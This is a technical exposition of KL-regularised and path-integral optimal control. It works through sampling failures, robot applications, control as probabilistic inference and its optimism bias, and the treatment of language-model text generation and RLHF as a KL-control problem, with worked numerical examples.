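A worse difficulty is that a few paths can dominate the average. Suppose that 1% of the uncontrolled paths have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 10, with λ = 1. The cost-to-go is then −log(0.01 + 0.99 · e⁻¹⁰) = 4.6. A simulation of 100 paths has a 37% chance of missing all the zero-cost paths, and its estimate is then 10.

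### The double slit

Kappen's main test shows this failure. A particle travels at constant speed from time 0 to time 2, while noise and control push it sideways. At time 1 it meets a wall with two openings, at −6 < x < −4 and 6 < x < 8. Hitting the wall has infinite cost, and the end cost is ½x², so the particle should pass through an opening and then return towards x = 0. Kappen sets R = 0.1 and ν = 1, so λ = 0.1. The problem is simple enough to solve exactly, so Kappen could measure the errors against the exact solution.

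With 100,000 uncontrolled paths for each starting point, Kappen found errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go, whose exact value is only 1.9 at x = 0 and 2.7 at x = 10. About 3 of the 100,000 paths from x = 0 should get through the nearer opening. More than 2,000 get through from x = 10, but almost none of them drift on to the region near zero where the end cost is low.

Kappen addressed this with importance sampling, which Todorov also used to correct Z-learning. For each starting point, he took the optimal noise-free path through each of the two openings. Each path consists of two straight lines, one from the start to the near edge of the opening and one from there to zero. Each simulated particle followed one of the two paths, chosen at random, with noise added, and its weight was corrected for the difference between the guided and the uncontrolled motion. With 100 guided paths per starting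 point, the largest error was about 0.1.

That is a thousandth of the number of paths and about a sixtieth of the error. But the guided sampler was given both good routes, which Kappen could write down by hand in this example. In general, a program has to find them by numerical optimisation, and the comparison does not include that computation or show what happens if the optimiser misses a route.

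### When to choose between two targets

With a single target, the optimal control often does not depend on the noise ν. For example, when there is no drift or state cost and the end cost is ½αx², the optimal control with time T left is −αx/(R + αT). It is also independent of ν in every problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Two targets change this. Kappen shrinks the openings to points at x = 1 and x = −1 and finds

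u = (1/T) · ( tanh( x/(νT) ) − x ),

where T is now the time left until the wall. The table gives this control for a particle at x = 0.5, closer to the upper opening, with ν = 1. Positive values push towards that opening.

| Time to the wall | Control with noise | Control without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

Without noise, the controller steers toward the nearer opening from the start. With noise and plenty of time, it steers back to the middle. The formula mixes two control laws, "go to the upper opening" and "go to the lower one", weighted in proportion to their desirabilities, as in Todorov's composition of solutions. At T = 2 the weights are 62% and 38%. The lower opening is three times as far away, so the push toward it is three times as strong, which more than makes up for its smaller weight.

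The change comes when the time remaining, T, falls to 1/ν, or more generally to a²/ν for openings at a distance a from the middle. Before then, the middle is the best place to be, because noise alone is likely to carry the particle as far as one of the openings, and effort spent on an early choice may be wasted. Afterward, the controller steers the particle toward one opening. Physicists call this kind of switch symmetry breaking. In a simulation with ν = 1 that began 2 time units before the wall, Kappen's controller kept the particle near zero until about one time unit remained. Kappen warns that in more complicated problems the best control may switch back and forth several times.

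Noise can also change which route is best. In another of Kappen's examples, a drunken spider can walk home over a narrow bridge or take the longer way around a lake. The bridge is 0.2 wide and takes 4 time units to cross. At ν = 0.001, uncontrolled noise would spread the spider's position by 0.06 during the crossing, and the bridge is the better route from most starting points. At ν = 0.1, the spread is 0.63, so the spider would almost certainly fall off the bridge, and the best route goes around the lake at a safe distance from the shore. Comparing only the noise-free paths gives the same answer at both noise levels, because it leaves out the risk of stumbling into the water. Sampling 1,000 noisy paths around them for each starting point gave the right answer.

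### Sampling with a better controller

The double-slit example shows that the average over uncontrolled paths can be exact but useless for computation, because most samples contribute nothing when success is rare without control. Kappen notes that sampling works better when the noise is large and when it starts from states that already have a low cost-to-go. Sampling is therefore often hardest from the states where a plan is most needed.

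Kappen and Ruiz show that any controller can generate the samples if each path's cost includes a correction for the control applied. The optimal control is then the sampling control plus the weighted average of the first noise increments, divided by dt. All sampling controllers give the same answer with infinitely many samples, but the weights vary less as the sampling controller gets closer to the optimal one. Under the optimal controller, every path has the same corrected cost, so one sample is enough. This is the continuous-time version of Todorov's result that the log-ratio of optimal to passive transition probabilities plus the cost-to-go is equal for all reachable next states.

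The result is circular because the best controller to sample with is the optimal one, which is what the sampling is meant to compute. But it suggests a workable method of sampling with a rough controller, using the weights to improve it, and sampling again.

### From paths to robots

Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal built their learning method, PI² (policy improvement with path integrals), on this kind of repetition. They argued that sampling a high-dimensional system under its passive dynamics would mostly produce useless paths. PI² starts from a movement that works to some degree, described by a list of parameters. It adds random noise to the parameters, tries the resulting movements, and shifts the parameters by the average of the noise, with each trial weighted by exp(−cost/λ). It then repeats the process from the new movement. The program generates the noise itself, so it needs no model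 of the robot, and the designer can choose noise that satisfies the noise–cost condition.

In simulated reaching tasks with arms of 2, 10 and 50 joints, PI² learned about ten times faster than three policy-gradient methods, which adjust parameters along an estimated slope of the expected cost. On the largest arm, its final cost was 2,800, compared with 19,500 or more for the others. The same researchers also used PI² to teach a simulated robot dog with 12 joints to jump over a gap. The first jump, taken from a demonstration, barely reached the other side, but after about 30 trials the dog jumped about 15 cm further. The demonstration probably mattered a lot, because local sampling can only find improvements close to the movement it starts from.

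Another line of work uses model-predictive control, which recomputes the control while the robot moves. The program plans a short time ahead, carries out only the first command, and plans again from the new state. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) starts each new round of sampling from the unused part of the previous plan. *GPU based Path Integral Control with Learned Dynamics* (Williams, Rombokas and Daniel, 2015) reports the first such use of iterative path-integral control on a real system.

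The most thorough early test was on a one-fifth-scale car. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) raced it around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps, over 100 km in all. Sampling 1,200 paths of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second, which they could manage only on a graphics processor. They also made two practical changes that leave the theory intact. They drew a small fraction of the samples, below 1%, without using the previous plan, so that the controller could recover if a bump made that plan worthless. They also changed the reference, so that the control penalty could apply to departures from a scaled copy of the previous plan instead of from the uncontrolled car. This separated the strength of the control penalty from the sharpness of the weights, which λ otherwise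 sets together.

The method is still in use. *CLIS-MPPI* (2026) describes a version that accounts for the delay between computing a command and executing it. On a real six-joint robot arm in a narrow space, with ten new commands per second, it avoided collisions and took a shorter path than the standard method.

Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, proved a bound on the error that finite sampling adds to the planned controls. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but contains the factor exp(C²/2λ²), where C is an upper limit on the cost of a plan. If λ falls from C to C/2, the same guarantee requires about 20 times as many samples. A higher λ reduces the number required, but it also keeps the weighted average close to the plain average of the samples, even when the samples are poor. This is a worst-case bound, and a sharper version depends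 on how far the sampling distribution is from the tilted one. In their simulations of a four-link arm, samples centred on a good plan consistently gave smaller errors than samples centred on zero control. *RGB* (2026) applies the same idea to a humanoid robot by sampling around the commands of a policy that has already learned to move it.

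## KL control as inference over whole trajectories

Todorov's derivation handles one transition at a time, while path-integral control weights whole random paths. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2012) applies this weighting of whole paths to Todorov's discrete problems. It shows that a controller's total cost is itself a KL divergence, so finding the best controller is the same calculation as updating a probability distribution by Bayes' rule.

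### The total cost as one divergence

A trajectory τ is a sequence of T states that follows a known starting state. Let p(τ) be its probability under control, p₀(τ) its probability under the passive dynamics, and S(τ) the sum of the state costs along it. Each probability is a product over the transitions, so the log-ratios that the controller pays at each step add up to log( p(τ)/p₀(τ) ). The expected total cost is

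C(p) = Σ p(τ) · { S(τ) + log( p(τ) / p₀(τ) ) }.

Moving the state cost inside the logarithm simplifies this. With

ψ(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(−S(τ)),

the cost becomes

C(p) = Σ p(τ) · log( p(τ) / ψ(τ) ) = KL(p||ψ).

As in Todorov's one-step derivation, dividing ψ by the sum of its values, Z, gives a probability distribution and leaves a separate term:

C(p) = KL(p||ψ/Z) − log Z.

The first term is zero when p = ψ/Z, so the optimum and its cost are

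p*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(−S(τ)) / Z,  C(p*) = −log Z.

This p* is the tilted distribution. Z is the average of exp(−S) over passive trajectories, which makes it the desirability of the starting state.

Suppose the walker has only two attempts at wading out of the bog. Each costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/4 without steering, and a night in the bog costs another 3. There are three possible trajectories:

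| Trajectory | p₀ | State cost S | ψ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut at the first attempt | 0.250 | 1 | 0.0920 | 76% |
| Hut at the second attempt | 0.188 | 2 | 0.0254 | 21% |
| Night in the bog | 0.563 | 5 | 0.0038 | 3% |

The ψ column adds up to Z = 0.121, so the minimum cost is 2.11. Of this, 1.33 is expected state cost and 0.78 is KL divergence. Without steering, the expected cost is 3.44.

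In Bayesian terms, p₀ is the prior, exp(−S) is the likelihood and p* is the posterior. If state costs are never negative, exp(−S) can be interpreted as the probability of surviving a trajectory, as in Kappen's simulations, where particles were removed at random. Trajectories under optimal control then have the same distribution as uncontrolled trajectories that happen to survive.

### From trajectories to the next move

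A controller needs only the probabilities of the next move. Summing p* over all trajectories that begin with each move would give these probabilities, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Passing messages backward from the final time gives the same probabilities in one sweep. The message m(x) is the desirability of state x from Todorov's linear equation, with a separate value for each time step. The optimal probability of moving to x′ is again proportional to p₀(x′|x) · m(x′).

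For the walker in the bog, the message is e⁻³ = 0.050 with no attempts left, 0.106 with one left and 0.121 with two left. The last number is Z again. At the first attempt, the hut has weight 0.25 · 1 and the bog 0.75 · 0.106, so the hut's optimal probability is 76%, as in the table. At the second attempt, it rises to 87%.

Kappen and colleagues credit Todorov with recognising in 2008 that his equation is a form of message passing. Todorov had found a KL divergence between neighbouring time steps in the Bellman equation. Their own contribution was to express the whole control cost as a KL divergence without using the Bellman equation. Any standard method for approximating a probability distribution can therefore be used to approximate the optimal control.

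This matters when a state has many components, such as the joints of a robot or the positions of several agents, because a table of messages needs an entry for every combination of their values. But often the components move independently without control, and each part of the cost involves only a few of them. In that case ψ is a product of small factors, which statisticians call a graphical model, and inference algorithms can work on the factors separately. The value function does not generally split up this way.

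### Why a quadratic control cost is a divergence

Path-integral control is the limit of this theory for Gaussian noise and very short time steps. In a step of length dt, control adds u·dt to the mean of the next state and leaves its variance, ν·dt, alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

(u·dt)² / (2ν·dt) = u²·dt / (2ν).

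The sum of this divergence over time is the quadratic control cost with R = 1/ν. Multiplying the divergence by a temperature λ gives R = λ/ν, which is Kappen's condition λ = Rν. Applying u = 2 for half a unit of time gives a divergence of 1 nat when ν = 1 and 10 nats when ν = 0.1.

The match holds only in the limit as the time step goes to zero. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) pointed out in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* that with steps of finite length, tilting also changes the variance, which the controller cannot do. For a single step with noise of variance 1 and an end cost of ½x², the tilted distribution has variance ½, which no choice of u can produce.

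### Blocks and hunters

Kappen and colleagues first tested approximate inference on a block-stacking task. Blocks stand in piles on a ring of locations, and each step can move one block to a neighbouring pile. With four blocks and four locations, they could compute the exact answer. The most likely plan for moving a tower to the opposite side of the ring was to spread the blocks out, one per location, and then rebuild the tower. The first block was equally likely to go left or right. With six locations and 11 steps, the exact method already needed about 15 gigabytes of memory.

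Belief propagation, a fast approximate method in which neighbouring factors exchange messages until the messages stop changing, found correct plans for four locations. With more locations it failed to converge, almost regardless of the number of blocks. The cluster variation method, a slower related method, found a correct plan in every run. When the task had no fixed goal and only rewarded concentrating the blocks, belief propagation gave no reliable result. The cluster variation method took about an hour per time step with 40 blocks on eight locations, and its solution looked right but was too large to check exactly.

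The second test was a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but must cooperate to catch a stag. On a 5 by 5 grid, a stag stood in the middle and a hare in each corner. Without control, the hunters walked at random. After four steps, each hunter on a hare earned 2, and having at least two hunters on the stag earned 10. The temperature λ scaled the penalty for departing from the random walk. At λ = 10 each hunter went for a hare, and at λ = 0.1 they met at the stag.

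The weights exp(reward/λ) explain the difference. At λ = 0.1, catching the stag has e⁶⁰ times the weight of catching two hares, so almost any detour is worth its KL penalty. At λ = 10, the ratio is only 1.8. The paths in the experiment follow the most likely move at each step, which makes the behaviour at λ = 10 look more purposeful than it is. At that λ, p* makes no trajectory more than 2.7 times as probable as it is under the random walk, so hunters who drew their moves from p* would still mostly wander.

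For larger games, Kappen and colleagues split the joint reward into factors of at most three variables and used belief propagation. Ten hunters on a 20 by 20 grid have about 10²⁶ joint positions. At λ = 10, all ten hunters headed for hares. At λ = 0.1, most teamed up to catch stags, and the few who were too far away to reach a stag in ten steps took hares. The expected cost changed abruptly near λ = 1, and more sharply with ten hunters than with four. Kappen and colleagues compare this change to a phase transition. The computation also became harder as λ fell, and for very small λ it sometimes failed to converge within 500 iterations.

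Results for two system sizes are weak evidence for a phase transition, though a sharp switch is plausible. The value of λ at which it occurs has no special meaning because it scales with the rewards. If they were ten times as large, the switch would occur near λ = 10. It seems too strong to suggest, as Kappen and colleagues do, that the result helps explain how cooperation emerges. Their calculation optimises one joint distribution for all the hunters, whereas in the original game neither hunter knows what the other will do.

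### When the environment has its own randomness

Tilting is exact only if the controller can set the transition probabilities freely. In most decision problems, it chooses only an action, and the next state is partly random. A trajectory's probability depends on both the choice of actions and the random transitions, and multiplying it by exp(−S) changes the distribution of both. The tilted distribution therefore makes favorable random outcomes more probable, which a controller that only chooses actions cannot do.

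This can change which option is favoured, as a lottery shows. A safe option pays 2, while a ticket pays 5 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 1. Tilting gives the safe option a weight of e² = 7.4 and the ticket a weight of 0.1 · e⁵ + 0.9 = 15.7, so it favours the ticket. In the tilted distribution, the ticket wins 94% of the time it is chosen. The correct calculation averages the reward over the draw before exponentiating, which gives the ticket a weight of only e^0.5 = 1.6 and so favours the safe option.

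| | Reference policy | Policy from tilting trajectories | Correct optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 50% | 68% | 18% |
| Expected reward at the real odds | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.73 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Objective | 1.25 | 0.91 | 1.51 |

The policy from tilting does worse than no steering at all, although its own calculation promises an objective of log Z = 2.45.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to one line of the recursion. His version of the theory, control as inference, adds a yes-or-no variable to every time step, whose probability of being "yes" is exp(reward), and then conditions on "yes" throughout. With Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and β = 1, exact inference gives

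Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ],

where the average runs over the environment's possible next states. A single very good outcome can dominate this average, and a very bad one hardly counts. Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. Its expected reward is −9.1, but the formula values it at 0.89. An appendix to *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) puts it vividly: inference assumes that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. If each action leads to exactly one next state, there is nothing to average over and the formula is correct.

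### Keeping the odds fixed

Levine's repair is to search only among trajectory distributions with the environment's true probabilities, leaving the policy as the one thing that can vary. Statisticians call this structured variational inference: it replaces a distribution with the closest member of a restricted family. The environment's probabilities then appear in both arguments of the KL divergence and cancel. What remains is the expected reward minus the divergence of the policy from its reference, and the recursion becomes

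Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

The repaired objective cannot exceed log Z. In the lottery, its maximum is 1.51, while log Z is 2.45. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as an artefact of exact inference. This seems right for most uses, since few designers want a controller that overestimates the probability of favourable outcomes.

The correction makes the equation for the desirability z = exp(V) nonlinear. Exact inference takes the ordinary average of z over chance outcomes, while the corrected recursion takes the geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average of log z. As *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes, the inference problem has turned back into a KL-regularised control problem, which needs dynamic programming or repeated policy improvement.

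Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, made a similar correction, starting from control theory. They add wind and rain to Todorov's example of a car on a hill and observe that, under his solution, the driver's control would "modify the weather". Their model divides the state into a part the controller influences and a part set by nature, and requires that nature's next state not depend on the current control. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each controlled move by the exponential of the move's average value over nature's possible next states.

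To compute those values without a linear equation, Bušić and Meyn start with zero weight on the reward, where the reference policy is optimal. They raise the weight gradually and follow the solution with a differential equation. One run gives the optimal policy for a range of weights, or equivalently of β. They tested the method on a drone that had to reach a corner of a 15 by 15 grid in changing wind. The problem had five wind conditions and 1,125 states, and the calculation took less than an hour on a laptop. Far from the target, the drone used little control, most likely because it did better by waiting for a more favorable wind. The method corrects the treatment of chance, but it still lists every state, so it doesn't help with very large problems.

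How much the type of inference matters depends on how random the environment is. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares several types on 5,000 small artificial problems with controlled randomness. Older types include summing over all trajectories and finding the most probable one. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that planning is a separate type, in which the policy can react to events but cannot influence them. Their approximate algorithm for it beat exact versions of the older types when randomness was high. When randomness was low, exactly computing the most probable trajectory worked better, so in nearly deterministic problems the quality of the approximation probably matters more than the type of inference.

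### A uniform reference, and a reference that moves

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the special case of KL control in which the reference chooses uniformly among the actions. The divergence of a policy from the uniform distribution over k actions is log k minus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Since log k is constant, penalising this divergence with weight β is equivalent to adding β times the entropy to the reward. Levine notes that any other reference can be included in the reward, so a KL-control problem with reward r and reference π0 has the same optimal policy as a maximum-entropy problem with reward r + β · log π0.

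Rawlik and colleagues instead used the divergence to solve the ordinary control problem, which has no KL penalty. They keep the environment's probabilities fixed, find the best policy for the current reference, make that policy the new reference, and repeat. The moving reference limits how much the policy changes in each round but, unlike a fixed one, doesn't hold it near its starting point. They proved that the expected cost converges to the ordinary optimum if the problem has a finite number of steps and the first reference gives every action some probability. In the lottery, the chance of buying the ticket falls from 50% to 18%, 5% and then 1%. If each round uses the tilted trajectories instead, the chance rises to 68%, 82% and then 91%, because the optimism compounds.

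The same problem arises when language models use tools. A model that writes every token itself has no environmental randomness to misjudge, but it does not write the output of a search engine or a code interpreter. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats tool output as part of the environment. Its objective applies the KL penalty only to the model's own contributions, and its training masks out the tool's tokens.

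## Text generation written as a KL-control problem

When a language model writes an answer without tools, the only randomness is in its own choices. Text generation then meets the assumptions of Todorov's linearly solvable problems exactly, and his formulas carry over with little change. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) was probably the first paper to explicitly describe sequence generation as KL-control. It used small recurrent networks to generate melodies and the character strings chemists use for molecules. A network trained on existing examples served as the reference, and the reward came from rules of music theory or measures of how drug-like a molecule was.

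### How the parts correspond

The state s is the prompt and the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Each step appends a to s, which gives the next state, sa. The reference model π0 supplies the passive dynamics, so without control the state moves from s to sa with probability π0(a|s). The final states are the complete answers, which end with an end-of-text token or at a length limit. Only final states receive a reward r, so in Todorov's units the state cost is zero at every earlier state and the final cost is −r/β.

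Because each token leads to exactly one next state, a model that sets the token probabilities also sets the transition probabilities, as Todorov's theory requires. A text only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, and one can compute the desirabilities one after another, working backward from the complete answers. In the walker example, the bog's desirability appeared on both sides of its own equation because the walker could fail to leave the bog.

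The match is exact for a table with a separate row of probabilities for every unfinished text. A real network computes all the rows from the same parameters, so changing one row also changes others. Training can therefore only approximate the theoretical optimum.

The KL penalty also splits up by token. As for any trajectory, the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios at each step. Once a text drawn from π has reached sₜ, its state at step t, the average of the next log-ratio is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities in that state. This gives

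KL(π||π0) for whole answers = E[ Σ KL( π(·|sₜ) || π0(·|sₜ) ) ],

where the average is over texts that π writes. Treating the whole answer as one action and treating every token as an action thus lead to the same objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this equality requires the absence of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a nat of divergence at the hundredth token would cost only 37% as much as a nat at the first.

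### The desirability of an unfinished text

A complete answer has the desirability exp(r(x, y)/β). For an unfinished text, Todorov's linear equation becomes

z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) · z(sa).

There is no cost along the way, so the desirability of a text is simply the average desirability of its one-token extensions under the reference model. Substituting the equation into itself until every text is complete gives

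z(s) = E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) ],

where the average is over the reference model's own continuations of s. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive the same formula and point out that it needs deterministic transitions. The optimal next-token probabilities are

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · z(sa) / z(s).

A token gains probability if the reference model's continuations after it have a higher average exp(r/β) than its continuations from s in general. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer cancels every intermediate z and leaves

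π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / z(x).

This is the tilted distribution, and its normalising constant Z is the desirability of the prompt.

### A two-token example

Suppose that a language has only the tokens A and B, and that every text is two tokens long. The reference model writes B first with probability 0.2. It then writes B with probability 0.1 after an A and 0.5 after a B. A text that ends in B earns a reward of 1, other texts earn nothing, and β = 0.5. A rewarded text therefore has the desirability e² = 7.39 and an unrewarded one has 1. Working backward,

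z(A) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7.39 = 1.64

z(B) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 7.39 = 4.19

z(start) = 0.8 · 1.64 + 0.2 · 4.19 = 2.15.

The optimal probability of starting with B is 0.2 · 4.19 / 2.15 = 0.39, almost double the original 0.2. The probability of B as the second token rises from 0.1 to 0.45 after an A, and from 0.5 to 0.88 after a B.

| Text | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
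| AA | 0.72 | 0 | 0.33 |
| AB | 0.08 | 1 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| BB | 0.10 | 1 | 0.34 |

The expected reward rises from 0.18 to 0.62, and the KL divergence is 0.47 nats, with 0.10 from the first token and 0.38 from the second (the sum differs because of rounding). The objective is 0.62 − 0.5 · 0.47 = 0.38, which equals β · log z(start).

The first token earns no reward itself, so its probabilities change only because of what may follow. After a B, the reference model is five times as likely to finish with another B. If the second token did not depend on the first, z(A) and z(B) would be equal, and the optimal policy would keep the reference model's probabilities for the first token. In this sense, a model that predicts only one token at a time can plan ahead if its probabilities already take later tokens into account.

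Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler objective that adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward but omits the new policy's entropy. The best policy for that objective is deterministic. In the example, it would write BB every time, with a divergence of log 10 = 2.3 nats from the reference model. Its KL-control objective would be −0.15, lower than the reference model's 0.18. For this reason, Jaques and colleagues considered the simpler objective a poor fit for generating sequences and sampled actions from its learned values instead of always taking the highest-valued one.

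### Linear but not tractable

The example needed three equations. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Its linear system has one unknown for each unfinished text, and linearity doesn't reduce the number of unknowns.

Dynamic programming usually saves work because many paths pass through the same state, so one calculation serves them all. In text generation, two different partial texts never lead to the same state, so no calculation can be reused in this way. Passing desirabilities backward through all the texts therefore takes about as much work as listing them.

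A single desirability is easier because it is an average that one can estimate from samples. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The method draws several answers from the reference model and averages exp(r/β) over them. It works well when the reference model sometimes succeeds, but when success is rare it fails in the same way as Kappen's sampling. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.05, the value of the prompt is 0.65, but a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no success, in which case the estimate is zero.

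Generating text from the optimal policy requires z(sa) for every candidate token at every step, so a good estimate for the prompt alone isn't enough. Sampling fresh continuations for all 50,000 candidates would take far too much compute. The practical alternatives are to learn an approximation of z or to train the policy directly.

### Texts with a short memory

The problem becomes manageable if the next token depends only on the last few. Different texts with the same recent tokens then count as the same state, and the number of states no longer grows with the length of the text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, solve this case with a single matrix. They assume that the reward is a sum of terms, each depending only on two successive states. If P(i, j) is the reference probability of moving from state i to state j and r(i, j)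 is the reward for that move, the matrix is

G(i, j) = P(i, j) · exp( r(i, j)/β ).

Every state at the end of the text has desirability 1, and each multiplication by G gives the desirabilities one step earlier. G is the matrix M of Todorov's method, except that rewards are attached to moves instead of states.

The two-token example illustrates this if the texts are longer and every B earns a reward of 1. With the same reference probabilities and β = 0.5, the matrix has the rows (0.90, 0.74) for A and (0.50, 3.69) for B. At the last token, the optimal probability of writing B after an A is still 0.45. It is 0.68 one token earlier and 0.75 two tokens earlier, because a B there also makes later Bs more likely. Far from the end, it settles at 0.76.

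Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the optimal policy always settles in this way when many tokens remain. The limit follows from the leading eigenvector of G, as in Todorov's average-cost case. Their main theorem is about best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As the text gets longer, the divergence per token between best-of-n sampling and KL-control tends to zero if n grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples.

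KL-control is still hard for real language models despite this result. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a memory of two tokens already give 2.5 billion states, and current models condition on thousands of earlier tokens. The assumption about rewards is just as restrictive. It allows a penalty for repeated words, but not a person's judgement of whether an argument is coherent.

### Language models as energy-based models

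The tilted distribution gives each complete text a score, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. Statisticians call this an energy-based model because physicists use the same form, with the score equal to minus the energy. In KL-control, the score of an answer is r(x, y)/β + log π0(y|x). The optimum of the RLHF objective is therefore an energy-based model over whole answers, while the network being trained predicts one token at a time.

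Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same distributions. They set β = 1 and include the reference model in the reward. A next-token model has a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the conversion from per-token rewards to logits is

logit(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa),

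where V(sa) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits in the next state. At the last token, the V term drops out. The right-hand side contains the value of everything that may follow, which is the lookahead of the two-token example in general form. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from nothing more than the chain rule of probability, and it turns out to be the Bellman equation of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

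Computing rewards from logits takes much less computation than computing logits from rewards. Finding the logits requires the values of all possible continuations, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the text. Recovering the rewards along one text requires one subtraction per token, plus the sum over the vocabulary that the model computes anyway. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering the rewards means summing over about five million logits, while finding the logits means summing over about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts.

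The model has to be trained even though its optimum has a known formula, because sampling directly from the formula would require the normalising constant or a slow approximate method. RLHF instead fits a next-token model to the formula, which can then generate text one token at a time. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes next-token models in general this way, as exact sampling procedures in which learned probabilities replace ones that would take too much computation.

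Blondel and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between the trained model and the optimum is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum length. Small errors can therefore accumulate over a long answer. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 over 100 tokens could add up to 2 nats.

To test the theory, they trained both kinds of model on the same data, with vocabularies and texts small enough to compute every sum exactly. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their learning curves were nearly identical. The test confirms the algebra at this small scale, but it is weaker evidence about how far large models plan ahead, since a network may be able to represent the right logits and still fail to learn them. Their proof that a transformer can approximate the logits also requires the network's width to grow with the vocabulary.

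### Replies from users and tools

In a conversation, the user writes part of the text. After the model's message a, the user or a tool adds a reply o with some probability p(o|s, a), which the model cannot set. As in any random environment, the correct calculation averages the value over the possible replies before exponentiating, and the equation is no longer linear in z:

z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) · exp( E[V(sao)] / β ),

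where sao is the text after both the message and the reply.

In the two-token example, suppose a tool writes the second token whenever the model begins with B, choosing each option with probability one half, as the reference model does. The expected reward after B is then 0.5, so the correct desirability is exp(0.5/0.5) = 2.72 instead of 4.19, and the optimal probability of starting with B falls from 0.39 to 0.29. A model that used the linear formula would start with B too often, for the same reason that tilting favoured the lottery ticket.

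An external response causes the difference only if it is random. A calculator always gives the same result for the same input, so each call leads to exactly one next state, and the linear equation remains valid if the KL penalty covers only the model's own tokens. Many code interpreters are also nearly deterministic, but a person or a search engine whose results change is not.

The probabilities of the replies still cancel out of the log-ratio of two policies. But *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) stresses that the probability of a whole conversation is no longer the product of the model's own token probabilities.

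Conversations also make planning harder. Murphy notes that a message's effect on the outside world is usually unknown in advance and may be irreversible. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) considers feedback that compares two complete conversations. Training on each turn separately would require a judgement at every turn and would miss the benefit of a clarifying question that only helps in later turns.

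### Reading values off a policy

The formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by β gives

β · log( π*(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s).

If a token earns no reward itself, its log-ratio measures how much it changes the value of the text. In the original two-token example, starting with B has a scaled log-ratio of 0.5 · log(0.39/0.2) = 0.33, which matches V(B) − V(start) = 0.72 − 0.38 up to rounding. We can compute this change from the two models' probabilities without solving a Bellman equation.

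Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, used this relation to infer costs from an expert's observed moves, assuming that the expert acts optimally and that the passive dynamics are known. Todorov's coin lands heads 27% of the time under optimal control and 50% without control, so the inferred difference in cost between heads and tails is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is the cost Todorov assigned to heads.

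With many states, their algorithm looks for the cost-to-go v under which the observed moves are most probable. It minimises

Σ a(s′) · v(s′) + Σ b(s) · log Σ p(s′|s) · exp(−v(s′)),

where a(s′) counts the observed moves into a state and b(s) the moves out of one. This function is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and the algorithm never has to solve the original control problem. A final step computes the state costs from v with the Bellman equation. Earlier methods for inferring costs from behaviour solved the control problem again and again as they adjusted their guess.

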